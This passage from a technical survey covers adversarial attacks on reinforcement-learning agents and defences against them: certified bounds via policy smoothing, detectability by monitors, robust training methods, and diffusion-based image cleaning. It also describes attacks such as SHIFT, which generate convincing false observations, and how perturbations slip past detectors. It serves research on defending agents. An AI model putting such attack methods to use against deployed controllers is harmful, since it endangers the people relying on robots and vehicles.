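PA-AD and the learned attacker meet this condition, but MAD does not. The definition covers only the attack's objective, not whether the computation achieves it. The learned attacker's objective met the condition in Atari games as well as on the robots, yet the attack did almost no damage in the games.

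#### Certification by adding noise

Certification gives the lower bound. Earlier methods tried to prove that an attack would not change the agent's action at any time step, so one unproven step could make the guarantee useless. Kumar and colleagues instead certify the total reward and allow individual actions to change.

Their method, policy smoothing, adds random noise to each observation before the agent acts. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the agent wins with probability at least $p$ without an attack, its chance of winning against any attacker with a total budget $B$ is at least

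$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noise partly hides the perturbation. The attacker can shift the distribution of what the agent observes, but the shifted distribution still overlaps the original one, and the overlap limits how much the result can change.

The proof has to cover an attacker who reacts to everything so far in the episode. Kumar and colleagues show that no such attacker can lower the guarantee more than one who uses the whole budget on the first number of the first observation. This reduces the problem to comparing two normal distributions whose means are $B$ apart.

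Suppose the agent with added noise wins 9,900 of 10,000 test episodes. At 95% confidence, the formula for sampling error subtracts about 1.4 percentage points from the 99% win rate, which leaves $p = 0.976$.

| Total budget of the attacker | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% |
| $\sigma$ | 84% |
| $2\sigma$ | 49% |
| $3\sigma$ | 15% |

These budgets are small when the attacker spreads them over an episode. One point of Pong takes about 100 time steps, and each new image has 7,056 pixels. If $\sigma$ were 0.1, a total budget of $\sigma$ would allow a change of about 0.00012 to every pixel of every image, or a change of 0.1 to one pixel in one image. Kumar and colleagues found that the guarantees do not scale to a full game of Pong.

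The bounds can still be useful. On single points of Pong and on CartPole, smoothed agents had a higher guaranteed return than undefended agents achieved under attack. The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their guarantee required, and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was too cautious or their attack too weak. They prove that no better general formula exists, because some combination of agent and environment reaches the bound exactly, but a particular agent may be far safer than the bound implies.

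Other methods certify different quantities. *CROP* (2021) gives separate lower bounds for the average return and for a chosen percentile of it, as well as an absolute bound. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a bound on the average directly by optimisation. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this approach to a measure that penalises unpredictable returns:

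$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\text{Var}[G], \qquad \beta < 0$$

They found that agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees, especially at large budgets, but that too much caution lowered them again.

### Detectability

Detectability is also a measure of strength, because an attack that a monitor catches at once may do little harm. The norm limits the size of a perturbation, but a detector can look for other signs. A small norm therefore may not make a perturbation hard to notice, although many papers assume it does.

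Suppose a robot receives its position 20 times a second, and the attacker may shift each reading by 5 centimetres. A constant shift to the left looks like a slightly misplaced sensor. A shift that alternates between left and right has the same norm at every time step, but makes the robot appear to jump 10 centimetres between readings, which is a speed of 2 metres a second. Comparing that speed with the wheel speed would reveal the attack.

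Images can also reveal an attack. Atari images normally contain no noise, so a program that checks each pixel against the game's few colours could detect a change too small for a person to notice. But a large change can look natural, as in the driving images from which a generator had removed the pedestrians.

A detector can also ignore the observations and watch for unlikely actions, which is how Chen and colleagues' detector caught many of AdapAM's attacks.

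Zhu and colleagues' definition of stealth covers only monitors that track reward, and it is strict even for those. Random noise lowered the MACPO team's reward from 526 to 497, with a spread of 55. If that spread is the variation between episodes, a monitor would need about 15 episodes to detect the drop, and the team could cause a lot of damage in that time. But a monitor that tracked safety cost would have a good chance of catching the MinMax Attack on MAPPO-Lag, because that team's normal cost was zero.

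A useful report on detectability names the detector and gives its false alarm rate, the share of attacks it catches and how quickly it catches them. At 15 decisions a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal observations raises a false alarm about every seven seconds, so its operators would soon switch it off.

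## Agents trained to resist, and attacks redesigned against them

An attack on a defended agent can fail because no perturbation within the budget is harmful, because the attack did not find a harmful one, or because it optimized the wrong objective. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated hopper to keep its actions stable under perturbation. Its average return was 3,704 without an attack and 3,698 under the critic attack, but their robust Sarsa attack cut the return to 1,236 with the same budget. The critic attack had optimized the wrong objective, since PPO's critic estimates the value of situations, not of actions.

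### Misleading gradients

A defence can also hide harmful perturbations from gradient attacks without removing them. Suppose a robot stops when a sensor reading is 0.5 or less and moves when it is higher, and its designer rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1 before the robot acts on it. The true reading is 0.46, which rounds to 0.5, so the robot stops. An attacker who can change the reading by up to 0.1 could raise it above 0.55, so that it rounds to 0.6 and the robot moves. But a tiny change in the reading almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM and PGD leave the reading where it is, while random noise succeeds about once in 20 tries.

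An attacker who knows about the rounding can mount a defence-aware attack by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding. One full step then makes the robot move. A learned attacker could also find the perturbation, because it learns from the robot's behaviour and needs no gradients.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* describes a similar effect in image classifiers, some trained in the usual way and others by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct label. On small colour photographs, one network's accuracy under PGD was 5% after ordinary training and 56% after reinforcement learning, while its accuracy on unaltered images was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower. The version trained by reinforcement learning had smaller gradients as well as the unstable step directions described earlier. But it still misclassified images altered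 with perturbations computed on an ordinary classifier, so reinforcement learning had not eliminated the harmful perturbations.

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't protect agents. Atari agents also learn this way, and a single gradient step is often enough to ruin their play.

The value estimate that an attack relies on can also have misleading gradients. Zhang and colleagues point out that a critic attack gets no useful direction if small changes in the action cause large, meaningless changes in the critic's estimate. They therefore train the value estimate for robust Sarsa with a penalty on sharp changes between neighbouring actions.

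A gradient attack can fail for reasons other than misleading gradients. The Ant agent trained to resist perturbations withstood MAD much better than it withstood the learned attacker, which uses no gradients. But PA-AD, which takes a gradient step at every observation, did even more damage than the learned attacker. MAD more likely failed because it seeks the largest change in the agent's action, which this agent's training had penalised.

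### A bound on the lost return

The training method follows from a theorem in the 2020 paper. Let $V(s)$ be the agent's expected return from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde V(s)$ its expected return under the best attacker. Then

$$\max_s \big(V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big) \le \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big) R_{\max}$$

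$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for a single time step. $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no actions in common.

The constant $\alpha$ is very large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 9,900, so $\alpha$ is 19,802. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. A perturbation that moves two percentage points of probability from "up" to "down" gives a bound of 396.

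For a robot with one joint whose action follows a normal distribution, a distance of 0.01 means that no perturbation can move the mean by more than about a fortieth of a standard deviation. For a Q-network agent, the distance in any state is either 0 or 1. If no perturbation can change the agent's action in any state, the bound guarantees that the agent loses nothing. Otherwise, it gives no guarantee.

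### Training for smoothness

Although the theorem rarely gives a useful number, it suggests what to penalise during training. For agents with normally distributed actions, Zhang and colleagues add this term to PPO's loss:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's mean action. The expression inside the sum is the one that MAD maximises, so the agent in effect trains against MAD at every state it visits. For a Q-network, with $a^*$ as the preferred action in the true state, the penalty is

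$$\sum_s \max\Big(\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} \big(Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*)\big),\; -c\Big)$$

It stops pushing once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$ under every permitted observation.

Attacking the agent during training, a simpler approach, did badly in the same tests. PPO agents that trained under the critic attack for half of their time steps earned 174 on the hopper task without any attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. The smoothness penalty raised a humanoid robot's worst return over five attacks from 884 to 6,074, and its return without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. At a budget of 1/255, the smoothed Pong agent described earlier kept its perfect score, but ten iterations of PGD cut a smoothed RoadRunner agent's return from 34,032 to 20,402.

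These agents were trained to resist attacks of one particular budget. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) attacked smoothed agents with a budget of 15/255, and the scores fell to about −21 on Pong and to zero on Freeway.

Sun and Zheng also tested a Freeway agent trained with the method of Liang and colleagues, which adds an estimate of the worst-case return to a smoothness penalty. Under PA-AD, this agent scored 12.3 at a budget of 3/255 but 21.6 at 15/255. They explain that at the larger budget it had adopted a policy of always moving forward, which earns about 21 whatever is on the screen. State-space attacks cannot affect an agent that ignores its observations, so a steady score under attack does not show that the agent is skilled.

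### Alternating training and memory

Smoothing makes the network less sensitive, but a policy can be fragile even without a network, as with the gridworld agent's table of moves. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore train the agent and a learned attacker together, a method they call alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The agent plays a batch of episodes against the current attacker and updates its policy. The attacker then plays a batch against the new agent and updates its perturbations, and the cycle repeats. The agent has to learn from the false observations it received, since training it on the true states gave worse results.

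Memory helps because a fixed attacker turns the environment into a partially observable one, where the best policy generally depends on past observations. Suppose a robot moves exactly 1 metre forward each time step, and the attacker can shift its position reading by up to 0.3 metres. A reading of 2.3 means the robot is between 2.0 and 2.6, so after the next move it is between 3.0 and 3.6. If the next reading is 2.9, the robot must also be between 2.6 and 3.2. Only positions from 3.0 to 3.2 fit both readings, a third of the range the second reading alone would allow.

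An attacker who adds the same shift every time gives nothing away, as in the earlier example of the sensor that merely looks misplaced.

The 2021 tests used six attacks, including the learned attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives average returns, and "worst" means the lowest return over the six attacks.

| Training | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, worst | HalfCheetah, worst |
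|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 636 | 1,086 | −660 |
| Smoothing | 4,292 | 2,511 | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 |
| Memory | 5,696 | −513 | 784 | 1,259 | −886 |
| Alternating | 4,894 | 33 | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 |
| Alternating and memory | 5,612 | 716 | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 |
| Alternating, memory and smoothing | 5,359 | 3,765 | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 |

Memory alone helped little, probably because an agent that is never attacked in training does not learn to check its readings against one another. On Ant, which has 111 sensor readings, alternating training also helped little until Zhang and colleagues added smoothing. The combination scored 3,765 and lowered the normal return by only 6%, whereas smoothing alone lowered it by 25%.

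#### What later attacks did

Later in 2021, Sun and colleagues published PA-AD, a stronger attack that lowered the smoothed Ant agent's worst return to −1,296. They then trained agents against PA-AD and reported that these were the most robust at the time on several tasks.

*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on newly trained smoothed agents. PA-AD was the most damaging of six attacks on three of the four robots. It reduced the walker's return from 4,875 to 997 and Ant's from 5,367 to 2,355. Two Ant agents trained with the same kind of penalty therefore scored −1,296 and 2,355 under the same kind of attack. The result depends heavily on the individual agent, the settings and the search for an attacker. Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers for each type of learned attack and reported the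 worst result.

Training against one kind of perturbation may not help against another. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports tests on agents that had trained under attack to drive a simulated car safely. Under random perturbations, their average safety cost was between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for an undefended agent. Under the paper's own attack, it was between 65 and 72. Where training under attack reduced the damage, it also made the agents worse at their task. On one drone task, the return under normal conditions was 553 with this training and 1,137 without it.

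### Cleaning the observations

Some defences alter the observation instead of the agent's training, by clipping unusual readings, averaging over several time steps or trying to remove the perturbation. Mohan and colleagues conclude in their 2026 overview that no defence yet works in every setting.

The most successful method on images uses the fact that a perturbed game image is one the game could never produce. Sun and Zheng train a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, on clean images from the game. When the agent receives an image, the defence adds a little noise of its own and then runs the model to produce a set $M$ of cleaned images. The agent treats each of them as a possible truth and chooses the action with the best worst case:

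$$a = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M} Q(m, a)$$

Suppose "up" is worth 8 in one cleaned image and 1 in another, while "stay" is worth 5 in the first and 4 in the second. The agent stays, because the worst outcome is then 4 instead of 1.

At a budget of 15/255, where smoothed agents collapsed, this agent scored at least 19.3 on Pong and 28.6 on Freeway under PGD, PA-AD and an attack on its preferred action. Without an attack it scored 19.9 and 28.8, slightly less than the smoothed agents. The comparison favours the new defence because the smoothed agents had trained for a budget of only 1/255. However, the new agent had trained for the same budget, and one advantage of its method is that it doesn't depend on the budget.

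On Pong, cleaning the images provided nearly all of the protection. Under PA-AD, an ordinary DQN agent with cleaned images scored 18.8, while an agent that chose actions cautiously but saw uncleaned images scored −21. The main practical drawback is speed, because the diffusion model that cleans the images has to run before every move, although a faster one gave similar scores.

This defence relies on perturbed images looking unnatural. Sun and Zheng suggested that an attack that changed an image's meaning as well as its pixels might require a stronger defence.

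### Changing what the image shows

They then built such an attack, SHIFT, with two colleagues (Sun et al., 2025). It is the attack that removed pedestrians from driving images without any norm limit. SHIFT also uses a diffusion model, but the attacker runs it. The model learns to generate the next game image from the last few images and actions. During the attack, a gradient steers each generation step towards images that make the agent choose an action with a low $Q$ value in the true state. A second network, trained to recognise natural images, keeps the result realistic.

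The two versions differ in the history they give the model. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so the false image stays close to the real scene but may lack a pedestrian. SHIFT-I uses the images the agent has already received, so each false image continues an imaginary story, such as one where the car has already passed the crossing.

The table shows both versions against the diffusion-based defence on Freeway, with ten runs for each attack. "Actions changed" is the share of time steps at which the agent chose a different action than it would have on the true image.

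| Attack | Return | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O did but reduced the agent's reward less, so SHIFT-O's advantage came from which actions it changed. Under SHIFT-I, the agent received half the reward it would have received by ignoring the screen and moving forward. On Pong, both versions reduced the defended agent's score to about −21.

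Sun and colleagues also limited the attack to a quarter of the time steps, choosing those with the largest gap between the best and worst $Q$ values. SHIFT-O then did much less harm, and the Freeway agent scored 28.0. SHIFT-I remained just as strong, with a score of 7.4, but the limit restricts it less. It continues to show the agent generated images between attacks to keep the observations consistent, so the agent never returns to seeing the true ones.

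These results show that the defence had succeeded partly because of a norm limit on the perturbations, but not that cleaning fails against small ones. If an attacker can replace every image with a convincing false game, the images contain no information about the real game, so no method that relies on them alone can recover it.

Such an attack can be detected in other ways. SHIFT-I's images drift away from reality, so a single true image would reveal the attack. SHIFT-O's images stay close to the true scene, but objects vanish abruptly, which an agent with a good memory might notice. Small pixel changes avoid both problems but don't change what the image shows. Sun and colleagues call this a trilemma and know of no attack that fully escapes it.

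### Why robust training lowers normal performance

Defended agents often do worse than undefended ones when nobody attacks them. To study why, Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with training that maximises the return under the strongest attacker. The second method lowered the return without an attack by 32% to 72%, depending on the robot.

Performing well under attack and performing well without one must conflict to some extent if a perturbation can make two situations that need different actions look the same. Li and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no permitted perturbation changes which action is best. Under that assumption, a single policy is best both with and without an attack, so the two goals don't conflict in principle.

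They argue that the problem lies in how training searches for a policy. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop when no small change helps. The strongest attacker sharply lowers the value of every fragile policy, so training can get stuck at a robust but poor policy when every path to a better one leads through fragile policies. In an example with two states and two actions, training got stuck this way from about a third of the starting policies.

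Their remedy, BARPO, combines ordinary PPO training with training against a weaker attacker that, like MAD, only tries to change the agent's action distribution as much as possible. The table gives average returns, with the worst result over six attacks. For each method in the final comparison, they trained 17 agents and reported median performance.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO, no attack | Ordinary PPO, worst | Strongest attacker, no attack | Strongest attacker, worst | BARPO, no attack | BARPO, worst |
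|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

The strongest-attacker method trains directly for a high worst-case return, yet BARPO achieved a higher one on every robot. This should not have happened if the method had found the best policy for its own goal, so the result supports the explanation that the search gets stuck. The weaker attacker alone raised the worst-case return by 4% to 209%, so the mixed-in PPO training is not the whole reason for BARPO's advantage.

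BARPO agents still lost between 34% and 64% of their normal return under the worst attack. The Ant agent lost only 4% under the strongest-attacker method, but its normal return was much lower to begin with.

### Keeping the task solvable during training

In January 2026, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposed another way to weaken the training attacker, by adjusting its budget to the situation. In the paper's example, an agent must cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent will still recover if an attacker hides almost everything from it. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, and more training won't help. A fixed budget is therefore likely to be too large in some places or too small in others.

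The proposal requires every training attack to leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the possible return within reach. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the constant in the bound.) Let $Q_{\text{normal}}$, $Q_{\text{attack}}$ and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ be the returns that the best possible agent could expect without an attack, under the chosen attack and under the worst permitted attack. The condition is

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

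If the normal value is 100, the worst is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach.

The choice of $\alpha$ also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, it learns to prefer a safer route if the gain in the worst case is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times what the route loses in normal conditions. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a detour that loses 2 points in normal conditions must improve the worst case by more than 3, while with $\alpha = 0.3$ an improvement of 0.9 is enough.

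These best possible returns are unknown for complex tasks, so the method estimates them from a slightly older copy of the agent. A critic network learns to predict the copy's return for each perturbation size. At each time step, the method tries 40 sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit, so that the critic also trains on other sizes.

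The researchers tested this on a HalfCheetah agent that had already learned to run, training it for another 30 million time steps. Agents trained with one fixed perturbation size resisted perturbations of that size but did much worse at other sizes. Drawing the size at random gave broader protection. The new method with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned higher returns than either alternative, both without an attack and at every perturbation size tested.

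The evidence comes from one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting. The main tests use the same single-step gradient attack as the training, so they do not show how well the agent would resist a learned attacker or PA-AD.
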